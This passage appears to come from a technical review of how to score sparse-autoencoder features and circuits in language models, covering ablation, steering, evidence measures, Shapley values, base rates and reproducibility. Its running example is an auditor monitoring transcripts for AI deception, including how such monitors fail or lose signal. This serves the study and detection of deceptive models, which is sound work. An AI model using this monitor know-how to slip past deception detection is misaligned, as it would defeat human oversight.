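To calculate p0, a researcher has to decide what "off" means. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual options.

| Ablation | What replaces the component's value |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero |
| Mean | Its average over the set of prompts |
| Resample | Its value on another prompt, chosen at random |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt without the relevant information |
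| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions |

Each option gives a different comparison, as does each choice of reference population in credit scoring. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zero ablation removes both a component's average contribution and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The two methods can therefore rank components differently. For example, one component's value might be 9.5 or 10.5 and another's 0 or 4, with each value equally likely. If the output changes by one unit for each unit of either component, zero ablation changes it by an average of 10 units for the first component and 2 for the second, while mean ablation changes it by 0.5 and 2. The first component contributes a lot to the output but accounts for little of how the output differs between prompts.

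Li and Janson also distinguish two ways ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows that the component was important. They measured the effects of attention heads and larger blocks in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, then compared how each ablation method ranked these components with how counterfactual ablation ranked them.

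| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this method's effect (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

The typical component appeared nine times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation. Both methods remove all information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the excess entirely to spoofing. This is a good reason to distrust large zero-ablation scores. The high correlation between optimal and counterfactual ablation scores is weaker evidence that either method is right, because the matched prompt used in counterfactual ablation can leave some useful information in place.

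A study's conclusion can depend on the replacement too. Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted with tokens of a given frequency worked slightly better on tokens of that frequency than on others. The advantage was statistically significant in all five models under resample ablation, but in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. However, the larger models could barely do the task under zero ablation, so there was little room for an advantage to appear. Li and Subramani, by contrast, reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

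The choice probably matters less for a typical SAE feature than for an attention head. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so its mean is close to zero. But zeroing it while related features stay active can still produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

Removing a component can also have a real effect on the output under study without that effect being specific to it. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of attention heads and larger blocks for six tasks in five models. With one of their two attribution methods, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific. So if removing a component reduces deception, a researcher should check whether it also reduces accuracy on arithmetic.

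### Do interpretable features steer better?

The distinction between prediction and effect would matter less in practice if a good label showed that a feature controls what the label describes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested whether good labels and control go together. The team trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

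The team measured interpretability using SAEBench's automated score, which reflects how well a judge can predict from a feature's label where the feature fires. To measure utility, the team amplified features while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the feature's concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The team tested 100 features per SAE, using five instructions to choose the amplification strength and five others to calculate the score.

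Kendall's tau-b, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the better interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Tau-b varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, although the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

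The team then proposed a rule for choosing features to steer with. It amplifies each feature, measures the change in the log of the highest next-token probability, and keeps the features with the largest changes in either direction. The rule is an effect score, similar in form to R, and does not use the label.

| Average steering score (maximum 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
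| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Earlier rule, based on tokens the feature promotes | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| New rule | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new rule more than doubled the steering score in every model compared with no selection. Compared with the earlier rule, it improved the score by 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper's headline figure of 52.52% is larger because it is the difference between the two rules' percentage gains over no selection. The scores remain low, and they may be inflated for both rules because the team tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best.

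After selection, tau-b fell to 0.08, which is not statistically significant. The paper's first version instead compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, and found −0.07. The low correlation after selection suggests that interpretability scores are a poor guide to which SAE will steer best. It is weaker evidence about individual features, because the interpretability score still covered the whole SAE, while the steering score covered only the selected features.

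### Six levels of claim

The six-level scale from Shi and colleagues helps clarify what each score can support. The last column of the table applies the scale to the scores discussed so far.

| Level | Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about the concept | Any of the eight confirmation measures, if clearly different from zero |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can recover the concept's value almost completely | Phi squared close to 1 |
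| 3. Identification | The method has found the network's own feature directions | Tests on artificial data with known directions |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | The change in output after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Ablation or steering, plus a check of the pathway |
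| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of tests it was not fitted to | Predictions about new interventions |

Phi squared belongs at level 2 because Shi and colleagues define recovery by the share of a concept's variance that the decoder explains. For two yes-or-no variables and a linear decoder, that share is the squared correlation. The feature that fired in 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and in 100 good ones had a phi of 0.591, so its firing explains 35% of the concept's variance. This is ample evidence for level 1 but far from enough for level 2. A different decoder might still recover the concept from the same activations.

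No attribution or label score reaches level 3. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. Gradient-based attribution can support level 5 only as far as it predicts the effect of an actual intervention. Even an accurate ablation score doesn't show how the feature changes the output, which might happen by a different route from the one its label suggests.

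Shi and colleagues present the levels as different commitments, so a claim at one level need not imply the claims at the levels below it. For example, a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing the computation behind it. "This feature indicates deception" could be a claim at any level from 1 to 5, so an auditor should ask which level is meant before asking for the score.

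### When prediction is enough

An auditor who only wants to know which transcripts to read can reasonably ignore causation. A feature that fires in most deceptive transcripts and few honest ones is useful for monitoring even if ablating it does nothing, just as a barometer helps people prepare for storms it doesn't cause. Causal evidence can't replace predictive evidence here, because a component that affects every task may well be active in every transcript, and it then wouldn't help the auditor choose which ones to read.

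The reply holds as long as the feature stays connected to the output. The invented feature at the start of this section succeeded because some prompts instructed the model to deceive. Among the 9,000 other transcripts, it fired 100 times and caught one lie, a precision of 1%, which is no better than flagging transcripts at random. An auditor looking for lies that nobody asked for would learn nothing from it, despite its precision of 72% over the whole set. A monitor therefore needs testing on the kind of case it is meant to catch.

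Intervening on a feature can also break its connection to the output. Sprenger gives the example of a swimming pool whose visitor numbers normally rise with the temperature. Once the pool closes for repairs, it has no visitors in any weather, so the number no longer predicts the temperature. Similarly, if developers trained a model until its deception feature stopped firing, and the feature had only been a predictor, they would have lost a way to detect deception without reducing it.

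## Combining the evidence of several features

An audit rarely depends on one feature. SAEs often spread a concept over several, so an auditor who finds eight features related to deception may want one score for the group. The obvious way to get it is to add the eight scores, but whether the sum is meaningful depends on the measure and on how the features fire together.

### Independent features

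Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive. Two features each fire in 80% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the honest ones, and they fire independently within each group. R and L use base-2 logarithms.

| | First fires | Second fires | Sum of the two scores | Actual score when both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts | 1,600 | 1,600 | | 1,280 |
| Honest transcripts | 400 | 400 | | 20 |
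| Posterior | 80% | 80% | | 98.5% |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Z | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.98 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.30 |
| L | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The two values of D add up to 1.20, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Starting from a base rate of 20%, a rise of that size would make the probability of deception 140%. Good used a similar example in *Weight of Evidence* to argue against D. A shift from 0.5 to 0.75 has the same D as a shift from 0.9 to 1.15, but a probability can't be 1.15.

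L gives the right total because probabilities of independent events multiply. If the features are independent given h and also given not-h, then

L(e1 and e2) = log of [P(e1|h) × P(e2|h)] / [P(e1|not-h) × P(e2|not-h)] = L(e1) + L(e2).

The modularity principle describes this case. Yuichiro Kitajima's (北島) *グッドによるベイズ主義的な確証度*, a Japanese paper on Good's measure, shows that only L gives the joint support as the sum of the separate supports when the hypothesis "screens off" one piece of evidence from the other. Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* reaches a similar result by showing that natural constraints on independent evidence rule out all but a very small class of measures.

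R adds up if the features are instead independent both given h and across all transcripts. Two features that both indicate deception can't meet this condition if they are independent within each group. In the example, they fire together in 13% of all transcripts, compared with the 4% expected if they were independent across all transcripts.

Independence given not-h is the half of the condition for L that is harder to satisfy. Good notes that it usually requires h and not-h to be simple hypotheses, meaning each one fixes the probability of every possible observation. "Not deceptive" is far from simple. Suppose the 8,000 honest transcripts include 400 stories about liars, and both features fire in all of these stories but in no other honest transcripts. Each feature still fires in 5% of honest transcripts, so neither value of L changes and the sum is still 8. But the features now fire together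 in 400 honest transcripts instead of 20, and the posterior when both fire is 76%, slightly lower than it was after the first feature fired.

### Duplicates, and pairs that work only together

Another way to score a feature is by what it adds once we know all the others. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, call this quantity conditional weight of evidence. It is the log odds of h given all the evidence, minus the log odds of h given all the evidence except that feature. They prove that these scores can add up to more or less than the total evidence.

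The sum of the features' conditional weights is too small when features duplicate each other. If two features always fire together, then once we know about one, the other adds nothing, so each has a conditional weight of zero even though together they may be strong evidence.

If we credit each feature with the evidence it adds given the others, the total is too large when features are informative only in combination. Suppose one feature fires when the model represents a claim as true, and another when its answer asserts the claim. Each fires in half of all transcripts, independently of the other. The answer is a lie in 80% of the transcripts where exactly one of them fires and in 20% of the rest, so the base rate is 50%. Neither feature alone changes that probability. But once we know whether one fires, learning about the other can raise the odds of a lie from 1 to 4, which is 2 bits. Each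 feature therefore gets credit for all the evidence the pair provides.

| Evidence in bits | Duplicates | Informative only together |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Each feature once we know the other | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Both features together | 4 | 2 |

Adding the features' separate scores counts the duplicates' evidence twice and leaves out the second pair's. Adding their conditional scores leaves out the duplicates' evidence and counts the second pair's twice. Ablating features one at a time resembles the conditional score, which is why the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small looked unimportant while their backups were in place.

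### Features that split or overlap

SAE features are often far from independent. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature for punctuation splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. No token is more than one of these, so the new features are mutually exclusive. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a related fault called sharding, in which an SAE learns several features for colour, each tied to an unrelated context. Absorption also prevents features from firing together, because the general feature doesn't fire where the specific one does.

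Suppose a deception feature has split into ten pieces. Each fires in 8% of deceptive transcripts and 0.5% of honest ones, and no two fire in the same transcript. When one piece fires, L is 4 bits. The other nine are then certain to be silent, so their silence adds no evidence. Someone who assumed the pieces were independent would subtract 0.11 bits for each silent piece and get 3.0 bits. When all ten are silent, L is −2.2 bits, but assuming independence gives only −1.1 bits.

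N is a better score to add here. Because the pieces never fire together, their firing rates add, and so do the differences between those rates. Each piece has an N of 0.075, and the sum, 0.75, is the N of a detector that flags a transcript when any piece fires. C and M add for the same reason. D is 0.6 for each piece and also for the whole group, so adding D over the pieces would wrongly give 6.

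Comparing the directions of two features doesn't show whether they duplicate or exclude each other. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have the same direction and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and always fire together. *C²R* (2026) treats both splitting and absorption as redundancy between features, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures redundancy mainly by whether two directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Features that are redundant in this sense may still fire in different places, so they don't necessarily duplicate each other's evidence.

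The answer also depends on whether a case is a single token or a whole transcript. The comma and period features never fire on the same token, but both fire in nearly every long transcript. An auditor needs to count joint firings in whichever unit the claim is about.

### The chain rule and Shapley values

When features are dependent, we can still divide up the evidence exactly by taking the features one at a time:

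L(e1 and e2) = L(e1) + L(e2 given e1),

where the last term is the logarithm of P(e2|h and e1)/P(e2|not-h and e1). This is the chain rule for weight of evidence, and it extends to any number of features. For the duplicates, the first feature gets 4 bits and the second gets 0. For the pair that works only together, the first gets 0 and the second gets 2. Both totals are now correct.

Good acknowledges that D and R also obey a chain rule. In the example of two independent features, the first feature's firing raises the probability of deception by 60 percentage points and the second's raises it by another 18.5, which add up to the actual D for both together. So values of D can be added if each is measured from the probability reached after the previous feature. Only L gives independent features the same scores whether they are measured separately or in sequence.

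The drawback is that credit depends on the order. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues point out that images, unlike sequences, have no natural order, so they trained their estimator on blocks of pixels in random orders. Features active on the same token have no natural order either.

Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Each duplicate receives 4 bits in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 2. Each feature in the other pair has a Shapley value of 1. The values always add up to the total, but a feature with a Shapley value of 2 might be a dispensable copy or half of an essential pair. To find out which, an auditor also needs the feature's score on its own and its conditional score.

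Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require the evidence from every subset of features. For credit records divided into six parts, Sudjianto and Burakov had to fit 62 additional models. A group of 20 features has over a million subsets.

### When Shapley scores equal evidence

Most published Shapley scores divide up a model's output, which isn't necessarily the same as dividing up evidence. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that the two agree under three conditions:

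1. The model's probabilities match the true ones.
2. The calculation averages over absent inputs, using the values they take in cases that share the inputs already included.
3. It averages probabilities and converts the result to log odds afterwards.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that, given what we know so far, the log odds of an outcome are equally likely to be 0 or 4 (in natural logarithms, not bits). Their average is 2. But the corresponding probabilities are 50% and 98.2%, which average 74.1%. That is the true probability of the outcome, so the correct log odds are 1.05, and the average of 2 is almost double that.

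These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so scores that break them might still agree with the evidence in a particular case. If h is "the model produces this token", a language model meets the first condition when it samples from its own probabilities. Common ways of scoring features break the other conditions. Ablation to zero doesn't average over the values a feature would normally take, and researchers often average effects on logits.

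Averaging log odds changes the scores even for independent features. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) derives an exact formula for a classifier that assumes its inputs are independent within each class. An input's Shapley value is its L minus its average L over all cases. The first feature in this section has an L of 4 bits when it fires and −2.2 when it doesn't, and its average is −1.0, so its Shapley values are 5.0 and −1.2 bits. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) points out that subtracting the average shifts every case by the same amount, so the distances between cases don't change. But the average differs between features, so subtracting it could change which feature ranks first in a given transcript.

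### Evidence in credit records

Sudjianto and Burakov experiment on models that predict whether a loan applicant will default, not on language models. To illustrate conditional evidence, they describe an applicant whose probability of default is 10% given everything except revolving credit, such as credit cards, and 20% once that information is added. The odds of default grow by a factor of 2.25, so revolving credit provides 0.81 units of evidence, using natural logarithms as in all the credit figures. They treat the balance, the limit and the share of the limit in use as one part of the record, because any two determine the third, so each would seem to add nothing given the other two.

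One study simulated credit applicants so that the true evidence could be calculated, and estimated the evidence for real home-equity credit records. It summarised each part of the record by that part's average evidence among defaulters minus its average among everyone else.

| How they scored each part | Sum over the parts, simulation | Sum over the parts, real records |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.56 | 1.83 |
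| Once the rest is known | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| Averaged over all orders | 2.51 | 1.32 |
| Whole record, for comparison | 2.51 | 1.32 |

In the simulation, adding the separate scores nearly doubled the total, because four of the six parts reflect the same underlying financial stress. Installment debt scored 0.68 alone but only 0.01 once the other parts were known. The score for the age of the credit file rose from 0.07 to 0.16, because the direction of its effect depends on the use of revolving credit, so its effects mostly cancel out across the population.

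Conditional evidence is hard to estimate because it requires the probability of default given only the other parts. The team compared training a second model on actual defaults with training it to reproduce the full model's predictions from the remaining parts. The second method was more accurate for every part, with typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for the first. However, it also reproduces the full model's mistakes, so it may do less well when the full model is worse than the good one simulated here.

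A bank that declines an applicant has to explain why the applicant's score was worse than a passing one. Sudjianto and Burakov used Shapley values to divide the gap between the two scores, replacing parts of a passing applicant's record with the declined applicant's. One simulated applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. They compared this applicant first with 50 people drawn from everyone who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 narrowly passing people whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant.

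| | Random narrow passers | Most similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revolving credit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an account at least 30 days past due | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total gap in log odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The main reason for the decline changed from delinquency to revolving credit, although the applicant and the model stayed the same. Everyone in the second group had also been delinquent, so delinquency explained less of the gap. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was large, but the leading factor changed for 32% of declined applicants. The applicant's conditional evidence doesn't depend on the comparison group and was adverse for both delinquency (2.01) and revolving credit (1.05).

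The proofs about sums, the chain rule and the three conditions are mathematical, so they apply to SAE features as much as to credit records. The sizes of the errors, the better estimation method and the 32% do not carry over to SAE features, so we cannot infer from them how often a different set of comparison prompts would change the leading feature in a language model.

### Tests on SAE features

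In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small neural network to classify film reviews as positive or negative from 116 SAE features in GPT-2 small, then calculated Shapley scores for how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers. The Shapley scores and two gradient-based scores agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But the Shapley scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of each feature's steering effect on the language model, and no significant correlation with the direction of the effect. The Shapley scores are for the classifier, which only predicts sentiment from the features, so even perfect Shapley values need not match the features' effects on the language model.

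The effects of features on an output can also fail to add up, for the same reasons that their evidence can. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features on each prompt, removed random subsets of them, and measured how the output changed. They fitted one effect per feature and added these effects to predict how the output would change for other subsets. The sums left some variation unexplained in all 57 settings, though often only a little. In the 18 main settings, the predicted and actual rankings of subsets had an average correlation of 0.978, which rose to 0.996 when they added a term for each pair of features.

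Sums did much worse when the team steered a Llama model with combinations of 16 published features on 1,400 exam questions. The sums left about 64% of the variation unexplained, with a rank correlation of 0.587. Adding pair terms reduced the unexplained share to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.779.

Even the good results don't justify adding up ordinary ablation scores. The fitted effects are averages over many combinations of the other features, whereas an ordinary ablation removes one feature from an otherwise intact model. Two features that can fully substitute for each other would both get ablation scores of zero, but the fitted effects split their combined effect between them. An auditor who wants to know what a group of features does should remove the whole group at once.

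## Base rates, small samples and thresholds

Misconduct is rare in ordinary use, so researchers often test features on a set where half the transcripts are bad. This gives them enough bad cases to study, but it changes most of the scores even if the feature behaves the same.

### What a balanced test set changes

The feature that fired in 80 of 100 bad transcripts and in 100 of 9,900 good ones has a likelihood ratio (the ratio inside L) of 79. The next table compares the original collection with two samples from it, one with equal numbers of bad and good transcripts, and one with equal numbers of transcripts where the feature fires and where it doesn't.

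| | All transcripts | Half bad, half good | Half firing, half silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 50% | 22% |
| Precision | 44% | 99% | 44% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 99.5% |
| D | 0.434 | 0.488 | 0.221 |
| R | 5.47 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| L | 6.31 | 6.31 | 1.48 |
| Z | 0.439 | 0.975 | 0.285 |
| S | 0.442 | 0.819 | 0.442 |
| N | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.638 |
| M | 0.782 | 0.395 | 0.495 |
| C | 0.0078 | 0.197 | 0.111 |

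Balancing the numbers of bad and good transcripts leaves L and N unchanged, because both depend only on how often the feature fires within each group. Sampling by whether the feature fires instead preserves P(h|e) and P(h|not-e), so it leaves precision and S unchanged.

The odds ratio keeps the same value under both kinds of sampling, which none of the eight measures does. It divides the odds of the behaviour when the feature fires (80 to 100) by the odds when it is silent (20 to 9,800), which gives 392 in all three columns. But its logarithm has the same size for the feature's silence as for its firing, which was the objection to S in the example of the jack and the face card.

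A researcher with a balanced set can still work out the precision in ordinary use by multiplying the odds at the ordinary base rate by the likelihood ratio. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* gives this rule for examiners who judge whether two cartridge cases came from the same gun. For the feature above, the rule recovers the precision of 44%, which would fall to 0.8% if only one transcript in 10,000 were bad.

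The calculation is accurate only to the extent that the good transcripts in the test set resemble those in ordinary use. Suppose that fiction makes up 5% of the good transcripts in ordinary use but none of those in the test set, and that the feature fires in 20% of the fiction. The likelihood ratio in ordinary use is then about 41 instead of 79, and the precision is 29%.

### When a score rests on a few cases

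The rarer but more precise feature from the earlier comparison fired in 12 transcripts, 10 of them bad. Its likelihood ratio of 495 therefore depends on just two false alarms. The next table shows how its scores would change if chance had made these counts slightly different.

| False alarms | Likelihood ratio | L | D | Likelihood ratio after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.990 | 2,059 |
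| 1 | 990 | 9.95 | 0.899 | 686 |
| 2 | 495 | 8.95 | 0.823 | 412 |
| 3 | 330 | 8.37 | 0.759 | 294 |

Raising the number of false alarms from two to three would lower the likelihood ratio by a third but D by only 8%. L, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, would fall by 7%, so taking the logarithm removes most of the difference in sensitivity. But with no false alarms, L is infinite, while D can't exceed 0.99.

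Smoothing avoids infinite values by adding a small amount to each of the four counts. The last column shows the result of adding half a transcript to each. This has a modest effect when there are a few false alarms, but when there are none, the result depends mostly on the amount added. Adding a whole transcript to each count would give 1,068 in the first row instead of 2,059.

Smoothing also doesn't remove features that got lucky once. A feature that fired in a single transcript, which happened to be bad, has a smoothed likelihood ratio of 294, still well above the common feature's 79. An interval shows how little we know about it. If the feature fires in *a* of *n* bad transcripts and *b* of *m* good ones, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is approximately

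√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m).

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. It runs from 64 to 99 for the common feature and from 110 to 2,230 for the rare one. For the feature that fired once, the smoothed counts give 12 to about 7,200, so ranking by the lower ends puts it last. These intervals are rough when the counts are this small, but their width depends mainly on the number of firings. Even with ten thousand transcripts, the interval is wide if only two of them are false alarms.

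Balanced sets also usually contain few good transcripts, which makes the false-alarm rate hard to estimate. If a feature never fires in 1,000 good transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With a recall of 80%, its precision could then be as low as about 73% at a base rate of 1%, and 21% at a base rate of 0.1%. An auditor who cares about rare misconduct therefore needs many good transcripts as well as enough bad ones.

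### Picking the best of thousands

A search through a whole SAE will find impressive scores even if no feature is related to the behaviour. Suppose that 32,768 features each fire at random in 1% of transcripts. In a set with 100 bad transcripts, most features will fire in zero, one or two of the bad ones. But we should expect about two features to fire in seven or more, which gives each an estimated likelihood ratio of at least 7 when its true ratio is 1.

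Which features benefit from luck depends on the measure. If the useless features fired in half of all transcripts instead, the luckiest would fire in about 70 of the 100 bad ones. Its likelihood ratio would be only 1.4, but its N would be 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the lucky rare feature. So a search by L tends to pick up lucky rare features, and a search by N tends to pick up lucky common ones. The simplest remedy for both problems is to choose features on one half of the transcripts and report their scores on the other half.

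Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to choose features related to whether film reviews were positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an SAE for a small model, Pythia-70M, and gave each one a fake copy, designed to have the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the reviews. A classifier then used the originals and the copies together. If a feature is useless, its copy should get a larger weight than the original about as often as a smaller one. The number of copies that outweigh their originals by a given margin therefore estimates how many originals outweigh their copies by that margin through luck.

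This procedure selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 383, about 75%, carry no relevant signal. That doesn't follow, because the method might miss weak features and tends to reject a feature when another carries the same information. The 10% guarantee also depends on the copies imitating the originals well. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE features are never negative and are usually zero. Starting with the most active features excludes most of the rare ones, which an auditor may need.

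Correcting for the number of tests doesn't always prevent misleading results. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because they had tested many locations without making this correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it finds several directions in the activations that seem to correlate significantly with sentiment. A correction should remove these. But a simple classifier trained on the activations also predicts sentiment better than chance. This can happen because a random network still passes on some information about which words it received, even though it has learned nothing about sentiment.

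The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. A feature's score should be clearly higher in the trained network than in the random one, not just above zero. When several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, neither this comparison nor more data can settle which one is right.

### Would a second run find the same thing?

Retraining an SAE can change which features there are to score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In SAEs with about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another SAE.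 Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the output, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

The unstable features still carried some information. Groups of them covered the same small region of the activations in each SAE, but each SAE divided the region up differently. So if a "deception" feature disappears when someone retrains the SAE, an auditor should check whether a group of new features carries the same information before concluding that the original finding was false.

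Circuits vary with the sample of prompts too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports an experiment that repeatedly drew prompts with replacement from the same dataset and searched for a circuit each time, using three tasks and three models. The average Jaccard similarity between two circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that similarity share about 72% of their connections. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the average similarity exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 samples.

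Some of this variation comes from the estimates. Integrated gradients, the usual method, gives equal weight to every step between the two prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes weighting each step by how far the activation moved at that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits found this way overlapped at least as much as those from the older method, and often more.

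Better estimates don't help if the model works differently on different prompts. The same paper found separate circuits for individual prompts on a task that requires matching a verb to its subject. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentences' phrasing, with almost no overlap between the groups. The other study found that rephrasing changed circuits less than resampling did, with an average similarity of 0.799. But it did not rephrase the verb task, and it compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. An average over several phrasings can look stable while describing no single phrasing well, so the two results may be compatible.

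Conti and colleagues used the weight of evidence to measure stability. They compared the prior probability of a set of inputs with how often repeated runs of LIME or SHAP selected that set. When they took the set from the method's own average scores, SHAP was much more consistent than LIME. They tested 50 predictions in each of four datasets.

| Dataset | LIME: weight of +∞ | LIME: weight of −∞ | SHAP: weight of +∞ |
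|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Mobile phone prices | 0 | 5 | 41 |
| Customer churn | 5 | 0 | 50 |

A weight of +∞ means that every run selected the set. In the five cases with a weight of −∞, no run selected the inputs that the average scores picked out. These infinities have the same cause as the infinite L of a feature without false alarms. If 50 out of 50 runs select a set of two inputs, adding half a run to both the selected and unselected counts would reduce the weight from infinity to about 8.2 bits. If a method is almost deterministic, 50 runs are closer to one observation repeated 50 times than to 50 separate observations.

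Other experiments by the team show why agreement between runs doesn't establish correctness. For a model that predicts Titanic survival, they tested the historical claim that sex and ticket class mattered most. SHAP gave a weight of +∞ for 23 passengers and −∞ for the other 27, and was equally consistent in both groups. Its results for the 27 may also be right, because age or another input could have mattered more to the model for them.

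In artificial data, the team knew which three of ten inputs carried the original information. The other seven were noisy mixtures of those three. When there was little noise, the model relied heavily on the mixtures, so LIME's selections matched the model's own ranking of the inputs much better than they matched the three original inputs. A stable explanation can therefore describe the model accurately without identifying the inputs that carry the original information. With intermediate noise, LIME's selections matched the original inputs better than they matched the model's ranking. The team suspects that LIME was sampling too widely around each case, since the gap shrank when they narrowed the range.

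### Cut-offs and costs

Researchers often report every feature whose score exceeds a cut-off. For one behaviour in one set of transcripts, any cut-off on D has an equivalent cut-off on R, L, Z and precision, because all five rank the features identically. The equivalent cut-offs change with the base rate. The next table shows what a cut-off of 0.4 on D requires.

| Base rate | R when D is 0.4 | Likelihood ratio when D is 0.4 | Precision if the likelihood ratio is 79 |
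|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.65 | 669 | 7% |
| 1% | 5.36 | 69 | 44% |
| 10% | 2.32 | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.85 | 9 | 99% |
| 70% | Impossible | Impossible | 99.5% |

If an audit applies this cut-off to several behaviours, a feature needs a much higher L to pass when the behaviour is rare, and no feature can pass for a behaviour that occurs in 70% of transcripts. A fixed cut-off on L, by contrast, accepts features whose flags are nearly all false alarms.

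A cut-off on L also needs a unit, which is set by the base of the logarithm. Good suggested a cut-off of 2 as a rule of thumb for which weights of evidence are worth attention. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 with logarithms to base 2, about 7.4 with natural logarithms and 100 with logarithms to base 10.

No cut-off on support alone can tell an auditor what to do, because the decision depends on the posterior and on the costs of being wrong. An auditor should act on a flag if

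posterior odds > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

Suppose that missing a bad transcript does 20 times as much harm as reading a good one unnecessarily. Reading is then worthwhile when the posterior is above 4.8%, which at a base rate of 1% requires a likelihood ratio of about 5. Now suppose that the auditor is deciding whether to accuse the model publicly, and that a false accusation does 20 times as much harm as a missed one. The posterior must then exceed 95%, which at the same base rate requires a likelihood ratio of about 1,980. A feature with a likelihood ratio of 79 is therefore more than strong enough to justify reading a transcript, but far too weak to justify a public accusation.

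The choice between features also depends on the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Using the common feature instead of the rare one finds 70 more bad transcripts and adds 98 false alarms, so it is the better detector only if a miss is more than 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Choosing the feature or the activation threshold with the highest N makes a hidden assumption about costs. The expected cost of errors is lowest when

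recall − [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × false-alarm rate

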